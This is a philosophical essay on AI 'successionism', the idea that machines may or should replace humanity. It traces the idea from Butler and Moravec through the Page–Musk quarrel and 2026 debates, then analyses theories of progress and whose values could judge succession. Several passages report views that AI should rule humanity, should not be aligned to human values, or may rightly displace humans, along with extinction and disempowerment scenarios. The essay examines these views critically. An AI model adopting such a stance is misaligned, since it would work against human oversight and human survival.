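# Human progress and aesthetic value if machines take humanity's place

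## What it would mean for humanity to give way to machines

Succession is the idea that machines will take humanity's place as the beings that shape the Earth's future. The machine or society of machines that takes over is called the successor, and people who think this would be good, or that somebody ought to bring it about, are called successionists. The idea is older than the computer, and for most of its history it was discussed mainly by satirists, novelists and a few roboticists. By 2026, some people who build AI systems were talking about it as something they might live to see.

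If machines take humanity's place, human history could be seen as progress towards them, with humanity as a stage on the way, or as progress cut short. It may also be a mistake to judge it as progress at all. A dance can have value without leading to anything, and it hasn't failed when it ends. Perhaps the history of a species can have value in the same way, for what it is while it lasts.

### Three cases

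People who talk about machines taking over often have different futures in mind. In the extinction case, humans die out and machines remain. In the disempowerment case, humans live on, perhaps very comfortably, but no longer decide anything important. In the transformation case, humans gradually turn into machines, for example by getting implants and later copying their minds into computers, until nothing biological is left.

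People in San Francisco are discussing the possibility that AI will disempower humanity. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a man at one of the big AI labs who expected a (hopefully benevolent) AI to rule everyone permanently once superintelligence exists, meaning AI that far outdoes the best human minds at practically everything. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no other and feared it less than everyone dying. Ruxandra Teslo found that many people in the city count benevolent machine rule among the better outcomes, though she had moved there only three weeks before and was reporting her impression, not a survey. Others in the industry reject the idea outright, including Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", in a post covered by Common Dreams in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

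The extinction case is the main test because it isolates the question of value without humans. Someone may call a disempowered world good because its people are healthy and happy, or bad because they have lost their freedom, but both judgments are about humans. Transformation has a similar problem, since its defenders can say that humans still exist and have only changed bodies. Neither answer works if humans are extinct, so any value in the later world must lie in the machines, in what they do and make, or in what humans did before they died out.

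How humanity ends is a separate question from how good the world is afterward. If machines killed everyone, that would be a monstrous crime, and it could easily distract from judging the world that followed. It helps to consider a quiet ending too, in which people have fewer and fewer children and finally none.

### From Butler to Page and Musk

Samuel Butler, in *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), proposed that machines were a new kingdom of life, after plants and animals. Butler, an Englishman living in New Zealand, sent the piece to a Christchurch newspaper as a letter signed "Cellarius", four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*. He described the lever as a primitive ancestor of machines and the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, as a recent descendant. He argued that people were creating man's successor "in the supremacy of the earth" by giving machines more power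 every day and more ability to regulate themselves.

Butler expected these successors to be stronger than humans and morally better, with no envy, greed or guilty conscience. Humans would become to them what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably live better than before, because the machines would still need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Humans would therefore be disempowered but protected by the machines' dependence on them, though Butler allowed that machines might one day reproduce on their own.

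Although Butler thought very highly of machines, he ended his letter by calling for war to the death against every one of them, and added that if people found this impossible, their slavery had already begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant, since the letter includes a joke about steam engines courting. Still, he saw that people can believe humanity's successor is superior and yet side with their own species.

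Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the other side. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected machines to match humans within forty years, or by about 2028, and then surpass them. He called the world that would follow "postbiological" and described the human race in it as "usurped by its own artificial progeny". As the title suggests, he thought of the machines as children, and parents don't usually think it a defeat when their children outlive them. He compared the computers of the 1980s to newborns who still needed their parents' care.

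Moravec's second idea, which belongs to the transformation case, is that a person is a pattern and the body merely carries it: "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is jelly." A copy of the pattern in a machine would then be the same person. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, questions this. It argues that the machine version would think far faster, forget nothing and have different senses and interests. Its tie to the original might be about as thin as an adult's tie to the baby in an old photograph, whom the adult knows only from what others say. If so, transformation comes close to extinction, because the humans are gone and something else has their memories, whereas on Moravec's view nobody has died. The two cases therefore differ only to the extent that a person can survive such a change, which philosophers have long debated.

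The best-known quarrel over machines succeeding humanity was between Elon Musk and Larry Page, then the head of Google. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that they argued late into the night at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. In this account, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and that the best would win. Musk answered that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", a person who favours humans over the digital life of the future.

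The physicist Max Tegmark was there too, and remembers the argument a little differently. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes Page defending digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, with an outcome that is almost certain to be good if people let digital minds go free and don't try to stop or enslave them. It isn't clear whether Page cared more about merging with machines or setting them free. The date is also uncertain. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel at Musk's 2013 birthday party, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. The accounts agree on the insult. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reported from the trial that Musk repeated it under oath in April 2026 and told the jury that OpenAI exists because of it. Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its founding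 mission at the time, so he had an interest in presenting its origin as a defence of mankind.

### The dispute over the word in 2026

For Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel met people who hold such views today. In September 2025 she attended an invitation-only symposium in New York on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to replace them. The organiser, AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, has his own criteria for what makes a successor worthy. He asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that carries it for now, though perhaps not the best torch. Samuel defines successionists as people who think AI is humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if humans then went extinct. By her account, they also think AIs could become morally better than people,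 so it would be wrong to hold them down, or even to align them with human values as most AI companies try to do.

Afterwards, Samuel joined Faggella and about two dozen attendees for drinks. Not everyone there fitted the definition. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and expected only a select group to survive. A researcher from a major AI company said he was fine with no humans surviving, because companies had trained their models on human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

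Samuel writes that this is not a fringe view. She cites the presence of staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the symposium, and prominent investors' praise for effective accelerationism, a movement for building advanced AI as fast as possible that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022. This shows that some influential people are willing to listen to the view, but not how many hold it. People go to symposia out of curiosity, and an investor can favor building AI quickly without wanting humanity to disappear. Faggella himself told a guest who wanted AI to remain a tool that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

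The word "successionism" is recent. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, from October 2025, uses it in trying to explain why the view spreads. It argues that people who build a dangerous technology feel a conflict, and that an ideology in which they are the heroes relieves it. This might explain why someone believes in succession, but it doesn't settle whether the belief is true. Earlier writers used other labels. The critic in The New Atlantis wrote of "extinctionists" and Tegmark of "digital utopianism", while David Price of the *Wall Street Journal* coined "cheerful apocalyptics", which Landymore repeated in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

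The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term does harm because it covers only the people who want to build AIs from scratch and let them displace humans. Torres writes that many others in Silicon Valley reject this plan but still want the world to be run by posthumans, who would start as humans and then merge with machines or upload their minds. Torres expects ordinary humans to disappear in that future too, because posthumans would be better at everything and would have no reason to tolerate for long humans who used up resources and were of no use to them. Torres therefore classes both views as "pro-extinctionism" and sees the dispute between them as one over which kind of extinction to have.

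A reader who knows only the term "AI successionism" could easily assume that anyone who opposes it is a friend of the human species as it is now, and Torres usefully corrects this. The rest of the argument is weaker. Torres's examples include Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has said that humans must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that digital minds might someday help humanity get past its physical limits. Neither statement is a wish for extinction, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. Predicting that a plan will end in extinction doesn't show that the planners want it. The prediction also depends on how posthumans would treat creatures they have no use for. Torres mostly asks why they would keep us, but people keep cats without needing them.

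On 5 October 2026, a day before Torres's article appeared, Musk posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (reproduced in Torres 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and then has nothing more to do. In an August 2014 post, included in Arena's *The Silicon Man*, Musk hoped that humans were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence and called it unfortunate that this looked more and more probable. His prediction has hardly changed in twelve years, but he now describes the outcome as a success.

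Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, concluded that Elon Musk, the richest man in the world, was ready to replace humans with machines. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) gives much the same reading, while IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) adds that Musk continues to warn of AI's dangers. Musk's post doesn't settle whether that reading is right. A bootloader stays on the disk after it has run, as the writer in Arena points out, so the image fits disempowerment at least as well as extinction.

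Musk's other remarks leave it unclear whether he thinks humans need to survive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, got the impression from an interview earlier in the year that Musk would be content as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. In December Musk suggested that humans could serve as a safeguard against a hostile superintelligence, according to the summary in Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026), which would require humans to still exist. He now seems to count the spread of machine minds as a success for humanity, but he apparently hasn't said what should happen to humans.

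### Good for what, and good for whom

People on both sides use "success", "worthy" and "desirable" without saying what kind of value they mean. Three distinctions from philosophy help clarify this.

A bus ticket has instrumental value because it is useful for getting somewhere, and it is worthless after the trip. An afternoon with a friend at the destination has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. Many things, such as a good dinner, have both. A bootloader has only instrumental value, and nobody would run one for its own sake. Anyone who takes Musk's image of humanity as a bootloader literally is saying that humanity's worth lies in what it starts up.

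Moral realism is the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. If children in a village torment a stray dog and every villager finds it funny, a realist says the villagers are wrong, much as they would be if they all thought the dog had five legs. People who deny realism say there is no such fact for the villagers to miss. Some of them hold that calling the torment bad expresses the speaker's own attitude to it. Others hold that it is bad only by the values of some person or society, and the most radical hold that nothing is good or bad at all. Most people who deny realism would still stop the children, because they care about the dog.

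Samuel leans towards denying realism when she writes that value is "always value to someone", although a realist could agree with her if it is simply a fact that some things are good for some beings. Faggella sounds more like a realist when he wants to ask "cosmic questions" about what is precious in the universe. A realist can hold that a world of machines would be good or bad even if humans were extinct and could not judge it. Someone who ties value to attitudes has to say whose attitudes count, and the candidates are the people who look ahead to that world now and the machines that would be in it.

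A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A baby, for example, has no duties and can't do anything wrong, but it would be wrong to hurt it because of what that would do to the baby. It would also be wrong to smash the baby's pram, but because the family needs it. When Page called Musk a specieist, he was treating digital minds as moral patients, since it isn't prejudice to favour humans over mere objects. Yet Tegmark recalls that over dinner that same evening, Page called the question of whether machines would be conscious a red herring. In Faggella's account of the flame, everything depends on that question.

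## What progress is, and whether the future has to be judged by it

Tegmark recalls Page calling digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Calling a step "next" and calling it "desirable" are separate claims. The idea of progress combines them, so people can easily argue for one and believe they have shown the other.

### What a claim of progress contains

De Cesare (2026), in *Organic Progress and Evolutionary Theory*, defines progress as change towards the better. The definition has a descriptive part (something changed) and a normative part (the change was an improvement). *Human Evolution and Progress*, from CARTA, a research centre on human origins, divides the idea in the same way and points out that organisms can advance in one respect while falling behind in another. For example, bacteria can make all their own components, but humans can't.

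A full claim of progress names a subject, a period, a direction of change, and a standard by which the later state is better. Someone who says that medicine has made progress may mean that since 1850 (the period) the treatment of infections (the subject) has saved more and more patients (the direction), and that fewer deaths are better (the standard). Most people leave some of this out, which does no harm as long as everyone fills the gaps in the same way.

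Whether there has been progress depends on the period and the standard chosen. German politics, for example, got much worse between 1900 and 1945 and much better between 1945 and 2000. People also dispute who gets to set the standard. In *Is Progress Real?*, the historians Will and Ariel Durant (1968) quickly rejected happiness as a standard, reasoning that people always find something to fret about and that children are happier than sages. They instead measured progress by how far living things control their environment, and by that measure they found plenty, since white Europeans and Americans were living three times as long as three centuries earlier.

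In 1921 the chemist Thomas Midgley stopped car engines from knocking by adding lead to petrol. This was progress for engines, but it also poisoned people, children worst of all. The Consilience Project uses the case to argue that a change can look like progress only because people ignore its victims.

In a story of succession with the quiet ending, births dwindle and the last human dies in 2400. By 2600 the machines have proved theorems no human could have followed, built settlements on the moons of Jupiter, and covered so much of the Earth with power plants that hardly any forests or large animals remain.

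Two people could agree about everything that happened between 2000 and 2600 and still disagree about whether it was progress, if they had different subjects in mind. For humanity, the period was a disaster, with billions of people at the start and none at the end. For intelligence, it was a triumph. For life on Earth, it was a terrible decline, unless one agrees with Butler that machines are a new kingdom of life, in which case life was doing better than ever.

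People are tempted to choose the subject of progress to suit the verdict they want. Intelligence, unlike humanity, would survive if machines took our place, so choosing either as the subject largely settles the verdict before anyone has looked at what the machines are like. Anyone who chooses one needs to argue that it is the subject that matters.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, many philosophers who think of progress in evolutionary terms regard even humanity as too large to be a subject of progress, because groups that live in very different conditions have little causal connection with each other. Such groups are more connected now than they were in the Stone Age, since nearly everyone shares one climate and one economy. The objection applies more strongly to intelligence in the universe, because its history would have to include creatures and machines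 with even less connection to each other.

### Direction without improvement

The history of life seems to show direction and improvement going together. Life began with something like bacteria, and some three billion years later there were orchids, sharks and people. Biologists have long believed that evolution makes living things more complex. *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* quotes the biologist Daniel McShea calling this "the conventional wisdom".

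In *Full House*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accepted that the most complex creature alive has tended to become more complex over time, but he denied that this shows a general push towards complexity. Life had to start out simple, because chemistry can't produce a lion directly from a soup of molecules. The first living things were close to the minimum possible complexity, which Gould called the left wall, so their descendants could spread only towards greater complexity. Some of them were bound to become much more complex even if every lineage changed at random.

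Gould compared this to a drunkard staggering along a pavement with the wall of a bar on one side. *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* explains that the wall makes him drift away from it, even though his steps have no aim.

A small example shows the effect. Sixteen lineages start at level 0, the lowest possible level of complexity. In each round, half of the lineages on every level move up one level and the other half move down one, except that on level 0 the other half stay where they are. After four rounds there are six lineages on level 0, four on level 1, four on level 2, and one each on levels 3 and 4. The highest level reached has risen in every round, and the average has risen to about 1.2, although complexity gave no lineage any advantage. Gould thought the most common level was a fairer measure for such a lopsided spread, and in this example it is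 still 0.

The most common level of complexity in life is that of bacteria, and Gould held that it always has been. Animals appeared only after about five-sixths of the history of life had passed, and more than 80 percent of named animal species are arthropods, mostly insects. Gould's list of the most complex creatures of each period runs from the first bacterium through jellyfish, trilobites, armoured fish, dinosaurs and sabre-toothed cats to humans, but after the first two transitions no creature on it can be the direct ancestor of the next. He thought that if life started again, it would almost always produce some complex creatures, but very rarely any that were conscious of themselves.

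In *The Pattern of Life's History* (1995), Gould said that "there is no progress in evolution", which is more than his argument proves. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* tested the drunkard's walk on the backbones of mammals and their extinct relatives, and rejected both it and the rival idea of a steady long-term push. Knoll and Bambach (2000), in *Directionality in the history of life*, see a clear direction in ecology, because each major new kind of organism has found new ways of getting resources. So there may be trends that chance doesn't explain, though Gould is still right that a rising record isn't enough to establish one.

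Even a real trend wouldn't settle whether the change was for the better. De Cesare argues that biologists can properly call some traits better than others. Gatti (2026), reviewing her book in *Silvia De Cesare, Organic Progress and Evolutionary Theory*, gives examples such as flippers that let seals swim farther and laboratory bacteria that came to grow faster on less food. These traits are better as means to surviving and reproducing, and De Cesare doesn't claim that surviving and reproducing are good in themselves. Gatti doubts that she has fully justified even this modest kind of "better". Successionists need a different kind anyway, because a flu strain that spreads faster than last year's is better in De Cesare's sense without being a change for the better.

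Someone who calls machines the next step of evolution may mean only that they will come after humans, that they will be more complex, or that they will win the competition for resources, as Page expected. All of this could be true without machines being better in any way that gives people a reason to want them. That conclusion also requires the premise that later, more complex or more competitive things are better, which is a claim about value that biology can't establish. The phrase "next step" is also odd if Gould is right that evolution was never a staircase leading up to humans.

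### Whether people must think of the future as progress

Perhaps human history is different from evolution. A successionist could accept all this and still insist that people have to understand the future as progress. That claim could be about concepts, a law of history, or what people need to hope for.

Describing a future without progress involves no contradiction, unlike describing a married bachelor, so the future does not bring progress by definition. Latin turned into Italian, and linguists can describe the change sound by sound without thinking that Italian is better. We can also imagine ten thousand years in which nothing improves. Someone could protect the claim that the future must bring progress by calling whatever happens progress, but *Progress, the Idea of* objects to this move in Hegel, the German philosopher who saw all of history as the unfolding of reason. It argues that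 if every conceivable change is part of a rational purpose, progress no longer means anything definite.

People can judge whether machines should succeed humanity without first judging whether history as a whole is going up. Those deciding whether to build a successor can't avoid asking whether the result would be better or worse than the alternative. That question compares two possible futures, while progress compares a later time with an earlier one. A doctor who picks the treatment under which a dying patient gets worse more slowly has made the better choice, even though the patient makes no progress.

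The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the most hopeful version of the claim that progress is how history works. He wrote his history of the human mind during the Terror of the French Revolution, which he didn't survive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that scientific discovery and political freedom strengthen each other and improve human life over the long run. He allowed for setbacks, and thought that even wars and conquests could help in the end by bringing scattered peoples together.

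Condorcet's mechanism is plausible and fits much of the following two centuries. But it describes what tends to happen while people have science and free institutions, and they could lose either. His allowance for setbacks also makes the theory hard to test, because a believer can always count the latest catastrophe as preparation for something good. After two world wars, few philosophers defend a law of progress. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers agree on a much more modest view, that progress is possible, local and uneven and has no fixed goal. Philip Kitcher, for instance, speaks of progress *from* problems rather than *to* some final state.

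A law like Condorcet's would do little to support succession anyway, because it is about what science and liberty do for people and gives no reason to expect anything good once there are no people. Hegel did believe in a law with a goal, but he thought history had already reached its highest stage in Prussia, where he lived, while successionists expect that stage to come after them.

In *Idea for a Universal History* (1784), Immanuel Kant wrote that one can regard human history as the carrying out of a hidden plan of nature, which would lead to a just constitution within states and peace between them. The plan works through what he called unsocial sociability. People want to dominate each other but also need each other, and this conflict slowly forces them to use their reason and live under law. Some scholars read this as a prediction. According to the encyclopedia, Kant instead thought people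 should act *as if* nature had such a plan, because otherwise hope and responsible action would be impossible.

This is the strongest case for thinking of the future as progress, since it doesn't depend on knowing what will happen. Still, people don't need to believe in progress to act well. A hospice nurse can see good reasons to come to work without a theory of history. Some projects, such as building a lasting peace, do require the belief that things could get better over generations, because no one would start on them otherwise. Even then, it is enough to believe that progress is possible. Kant's hope is also specifically for human beings living together in freedom. A successionist who wants to borrow it must explain why it applies to machines when no humans are left to live in the republics.

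### The people who build the house

In Kant's theory of progress, each generation builds on the work of the one before, so the earlier ones seem to toil only for the sake of the later ones, like builders who spend their lives on a house in which only the last generation will live. McCloughan (2003), in *Kant's Theory of Progress*, calls this "chronological unfairness". Kant noticed this disturbing implication himself, and thought it was puzzling but unavoidable. Individuals die too soon to develop all the capacities of a rational being, so only the species, which he took to be immortal, can do it.

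If humans go extinct, the species isn't immortal, and Kant's puzzle gets worse because every human generation works on the house and then machines move in. Moravec would call the machines our children, which may help, but Kant was already disturbed that the builders were working for their children.

One complaint about progress is that earlier generations have worse lives than later ones. That is mostly bad luck, since nobody born in 1990 harmed a peasant with toothache in 1300. Another is that progress turns earlier lives into mere means, which would be serious if it were true. But a grandmother's life can be useful to her grandchildren and also good for its own sake. The complaint applies only to someone who thinks a generation is worth nothing apart from what it contributes to the next, and the image of humanity as a bootloader comes close to that view.

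Johann Gottfried Herder, once Kant's pupil, had an answer to the puzzle before Kant stated it. In an essay of 1774, he argued that each people and each age has its centre of happiness within itself, as every ball has its own centre of gravity. Different conditions produce different ways of life, each with its own standard of virtue and happiness, which people can meet or fail to meet. McCloughan describes how Herder mocked the historians of his day for supposing that everyone who ever lived had been striving towards the ideals of eighteenth-century Europe. Herder called such histories novels. On his view, medieval people were pursuing their own ideals rather than working on Kant's house.

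Herder later turned this argument against Kant, who replied in a 1785 review of Herder's *Ideas*. Kant imagined the happy people of Tahiti living in peaceful idleness for thousands of centuries without ever meeting a more civilised nation. He asked why they would exist at all, and whether it would have been just as good to fill the island with happy sheep and cattle. Kant thought human life had to achieve something to be worth more than contentment. This is a fair challenge to anyone who puts all value in happiness, but Herder had also talked about virtue, and the Tahitians, unlike sheep, had songs, friendships and canoes.

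Herder's own view has a more serious weakness. If each age can be measured only by its own standard, nobody can say that abolishing slavery made the world better, because the slave owners' age can be judged only by the slave owners' standard. It is more sensible to keep Herder's claim that each age has value of its own, whatever it led to, and to accept that some ages were crueller than others. This is enough to answer Kant's puzzle, and it allows for progress in particular things, such as law or dentistry, without making progress the point of history as a whole. The Russian writer Alexander Herzen later attacked the idea of progress on much the same grounds.

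### Decline, cycles and change without rank

People who reject progress hold different views of history, and some see decline. In 1940, the year he died fleeing the Nazis, the German critic Walter Benjamin described an angel of history who is blown backwards into the future. Where we see a chain of events, the angel sees a single catastrophe piling up wreckage. Benjamin wrote that the storm driving the angel "is what we call progress".

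Others see cycles, in which civilisations rise and fall. The Durants leaned towards this view when they wrote that our civilisation will probably die like any other, and that it may even be desirable for new ones to have their turn. But they thought some achievements last, because fire, writing and the wheel have survived the fall of civilisations that used them. Succession by machines could look like another of these cycles, with a new species taking over instead of a new empire. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people still lived in Italy after Rome fell, whereas humanity might not survive succession.

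Decline and cycles need everything that progress needs, including a standard of better and worse. Without one, we couldn't say that a history gets worse or that a cycle has ups and downs. So a person who believes that humanity is in decline judges it by the same kind of standard as a believer in progress, but reaches a different conclusion.

The real alternative to progress is change that isn't ranked as better or worse. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll, whom Gatti sets against De Cesare, saw successive forms of life as different ways of being perfectly adapted, with no improvement from one to the next. A person can think of machines succeeding humanity in the same way, as one kind of thing following another. That might only mean that the two can't be placed on a single scale. It doesn't make them equally good, and it certainly doesn't make either of them worthless.

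### Moving progress forward by a year

The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that achieving further progress sooner would not necessarily be good, even if there has been progress, more is on the way, and everyone agrees on the standard for judging it.

Ord imagines a burst of progress in everything from technology to morals, which puts humanity a year ahead of where it would have been. The value of this advance depends on how humanity ends. If the end has a fixed date, for example because an asteroid is on its way, humanity skips a year at today's level and gets an extra year at the final level. If progress causes the end, for example through a weapon that somebody is bound to invent and use, the end comes a year sooner as well.

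Suppose humanity has five years left, and the value of each year starts at 10 and rises by 10 each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No burst of progress | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 150 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 200 |
| A year ahead, end a year sooner | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 140 |

With a fixed end, humanity loses a year worth 10 and gains one worth 60, a net gain of 50. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity loses the year worth 10 without gaining another, although life is better in each of the first four years. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, so the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

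Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives a general result for small advances. If the date of humanity's end is fixed, the gain is roughly the length of the advance times the difference between the final level of value and the present one. If the advance brings the end forward too, the loss is roughly the length of the advance times the present level. Neither formula includes the length of humanity's future, so a one-year advance is worth no more to a species with a billion years ahead of it than to one with a million, unless the longer future also reaches a higher level of value.

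Nobody knows which kind of end humanity will have, but one can calculate how likely a fixed end must be for the advance to be worthwhile. If *p* is the probability of a fixed end, *n* the present yearly value and *f* the final yearly value, the expected change from a year's advance is *p*(*f* − *n*) − (1 − *p*)*n*, or *pf* − *n*. The advance is worthwhile if *p* is greater than *n*/*f*. If the last years will be ten times as good as the present ones, a chance of just over 10 percent is enough, and Ord thinks this is a promising way to rescue the case for progress. In the table, where the extra year is worth six times as much as the first, the chance would have to be above one in six.

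Ord doesn't conclude that progress is bad. Standing still at 10 a year would yield only 50 in the same five years, though it would yield more than progress if it let humanity last more than fifteen years. He also allows that the simple model may be too pessimistic, since moving ahead by a year might let humanity skip a year's worth of danger. Some kinds of progress, such as better institutions, could also delay humanity's end. But he shows that a long record of improvement isn't enough to determine whether to speed up. Judging by fossils, the natural risk of extinction seems to be less than one in a thousand per century, and the larger risks appear to come from what people invent.

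Ord's method also gives no weight to progress itself, because it adds up the value of each year, and the order of the years does not affect the total. If the first row of the table ran backwards, from 50 down to 10, the total would still be 150. By this measure, a civilisation in steady decline can be worth exactly as much as one in steady progress. Someone who finds the rising version better must think that the order of the years matters in addition to what they contain.

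If machines take humanity's place because of technical progress, the date of humanity's end depends on how fast that progress goes. But Ord's curves measure only humanity's value, and he explained in a discussion under *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* that he doesn't mean them to measure all the value in the universe. A successionist would want to extend them past humanity's end to include the machines' years.

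Suppose machines follow the five human years in the table and last for another five, until an asteroid destroys everything at a fixed date. A year's advance now takes one year from humans and gives one more to machines. Humanity loses 10, whatever the machines are like. The total for humans and machines together changes by the value of one machine year minus 10. If a machine year is worth 100, bringing succession forward by a year adds 90 to the total. If the machines feel nothing and a year of their existence is worth nothing, the total falls by 10.

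## Whose standard would decide that the change was progress

Whether a year of machine life is worth 100 or nothing depends on the standard, and so far only people have set standards. That suggests a quick argument against calling succession progress:

1. A change is progress only by some standard of better and worse.
2. The only standards are those of valuers, meaning beings who care how things go.
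3. Once humans are gone, the human standard is gone.
4. So succession can't be human progress.

Opponents of succession might welcome this, but it would undermine their own complaint. If human standards stop applying when the last human dies in 2400, then even machines that boil the oceans for fun in 2401 do nothing bad by those standards.

### Judging a time when nobody is there to judge

It is hard to dispute that progress needs a standard, but moral realists deny that every standard belongs to some valuer. Even if they are wrong, the argument fails because it equates holding a standard with applying it.

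People can apply their standards to times when nobody holds them, just as a *Tyrannosaurus* was about twelve metres long even though nobody in the Cretaceous measured in metres. Most of the crowd at the Colosseum saw nothing wrong with throwing prisoners to wild animals, but people today who call it cruel mean that it was already cruel then. People can judge the future in the same way. Someone who hates litter can think it would be a pity if plastic covered every beach in the year 3000, even if everybody alive by then had stopped minding. Once the last human dies, nobody is left to judge by human standards or act on those judgements, but people alive now can still judge the world of 2600 and call it better or worse than theirs.

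None of this requires moral realism. Sharon Street, a philosopher who criticises realism, explains in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that antirealists can also accept that a value judgement may be true even if nobody makes it. On one antirealist view, a person's reasons depend on what she would judge after thinking everything through, so she can have a reason to ring her brother even if it never occurs to her. Antirealists deny only that values are independent of *all* the attitudes people have or would have on reflection. The attitudes people have today are enough to provide a standard for judging a future without people.

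The conclusion is still true if the progress has to be humanity's, since extinction leaves no humans to be better off, but this reason does not depend on a standard vanishing.

### When values change along with the world

Machines may well have their own standard, and they would be the ones left to apply it. If the human world scores 10 by human values and 3 by machine values, and the machine world that replaces it scores 4 by human values and 12 by machine values, then the change is a decline by the human standard and progress by the machine one.

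| | By human values | By machine values |
|---|---|---|
| Human state | 10 | 3 |
| Machine state | 4 | 12 |

Humans see a loss of 6 and machines see a gain of 9. The two columns have no common unit, so the total for each row depends on the units chosen. With the current units, the human state totals 13 and the machine state totals 16. If humans used units a third of the size, their scores would become 30 and 12 without any change in their preferences, and the human state would have the higher total, 33 to 24. Adding the columns makes sense only if there is a reason to count a point of human value as equal to a point of machine value, and that reason would be another standard.

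Humans and machines each prefer their own state of the world, so a successor's approval of itself is weak evidence that it is good. Machines powerful enough to run the planet would arrange it to suit themselves and approve of the result, whether their values were admirable or foolish. Machines that cared only about car parks would approve of an Earth covered in them. Suppose someone thinks a successor is as likely to be good as bad, that a good one would approve of itself 99 times in 100, and that a bad one would do so 97 times in 100. Learning that the successor approves of itself should raise her confidence that it is good from 50 percent to about 50.5 percent.

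Humans aren't neutral judges of their own progress either. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives this as a reason not to rely too heavily on the moral progress of recent centuries. Modern values have shaped the people who now judge that values have improved. The drift towards liberal values may be an accident of which countries industrialised first and won the big wars, or it may last only as long as it suits an industrial economy. A utilitarian who wants to maximise total happiness could also see decline. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, as they did until the late nineteenth century, over a billion people might now be enjoying life in the United States. Factory farms, which didn't exist in 1900, now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year.

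Moral progress could still be real. Abolition has more in its favour than the approval of later generations, because the slaves wanted it and slave owners who listened to them could understand why. Similarly, a machine's approval would count for more if it came with reasons humans could follow and accept by their own standards.

Values can drift a long way even if people approve of every step. Suppose people today rate their own world 10, their grandchildren's world 11, and the world after that 4. The grandchildren, whose values have shifted a little, rate their own world 10 and the next one 12. Each generation approves of the change it makes, but the two changes together lead to a world that people today would have refused.

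In *The Abolition of Man*, lectures he gave in 1943, the literary scholar and novelist C. S. Lewis worried about one generation choosing the values of the next. He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, including those not yet born. He imagined "Conditioners" who know enough psychology and eugenics to make their descendants value whatever the Conditioners like. Because the Conditioners have set aside traditional morality in order to redesign it, they have no standard left to choose by and can only follow their strongest impulse. Impulses come from nature, so Lewis concluded that humanity's conquest of nature would end with nature controlling humanity.

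Lewis's argument extends the example, which assumes that machines have values of their own. If engineers gave them those values, the machines' approval is worth even less, because it only repeats the engineers' judgment. His claim about the Conditioners is less convincing. People who doubt that morality is objective can still choose values for their children out of love, and love isn't just the strongest impulse of the moment. Lewis also collected Babylonian, Chinese, Norse and other maxims to show that civilisations share a morality, which he called the Tao. But these maxims come from humans, who also share a biology, so they are very little evidence about machines.

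### The point of view of the universe

Realists would say that the table needs a column for what the two states are really worth. If the true figures are 6 for the human state and 9 for the machine state, the machines are right and succession was progress, whether or not humans agree. If they are 9 and 2, the humans are right. So realism implies only that one side can be mistaken, and doesn't by itself favour succession.

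The most famous phrase for this idea comes from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. He wrote that from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", one individual's good matters no more than another's, unless there is reason to expect more good in one case. Sidgwick took the good to be desirable conscious experience, so on his view machines that felt nothing would count for nothing, however intelligent they were. But if machines enjoyed their existence a hundred times as much as humans do, they would have a strong claim to the planet.

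Bernard Williams, in *The point of view of the universe*, objected that Sidgwick's theory asks people to detach themselves from the dispositions that make them who they are. The theory even led Sidgwick to consider a morality that most people would be better off not knowing about. This is a serious problem for a theory people are meant to live by, but it matters less if the theory only has to compare two worlds, since a standard that nobody could live by might still rank them correctly.

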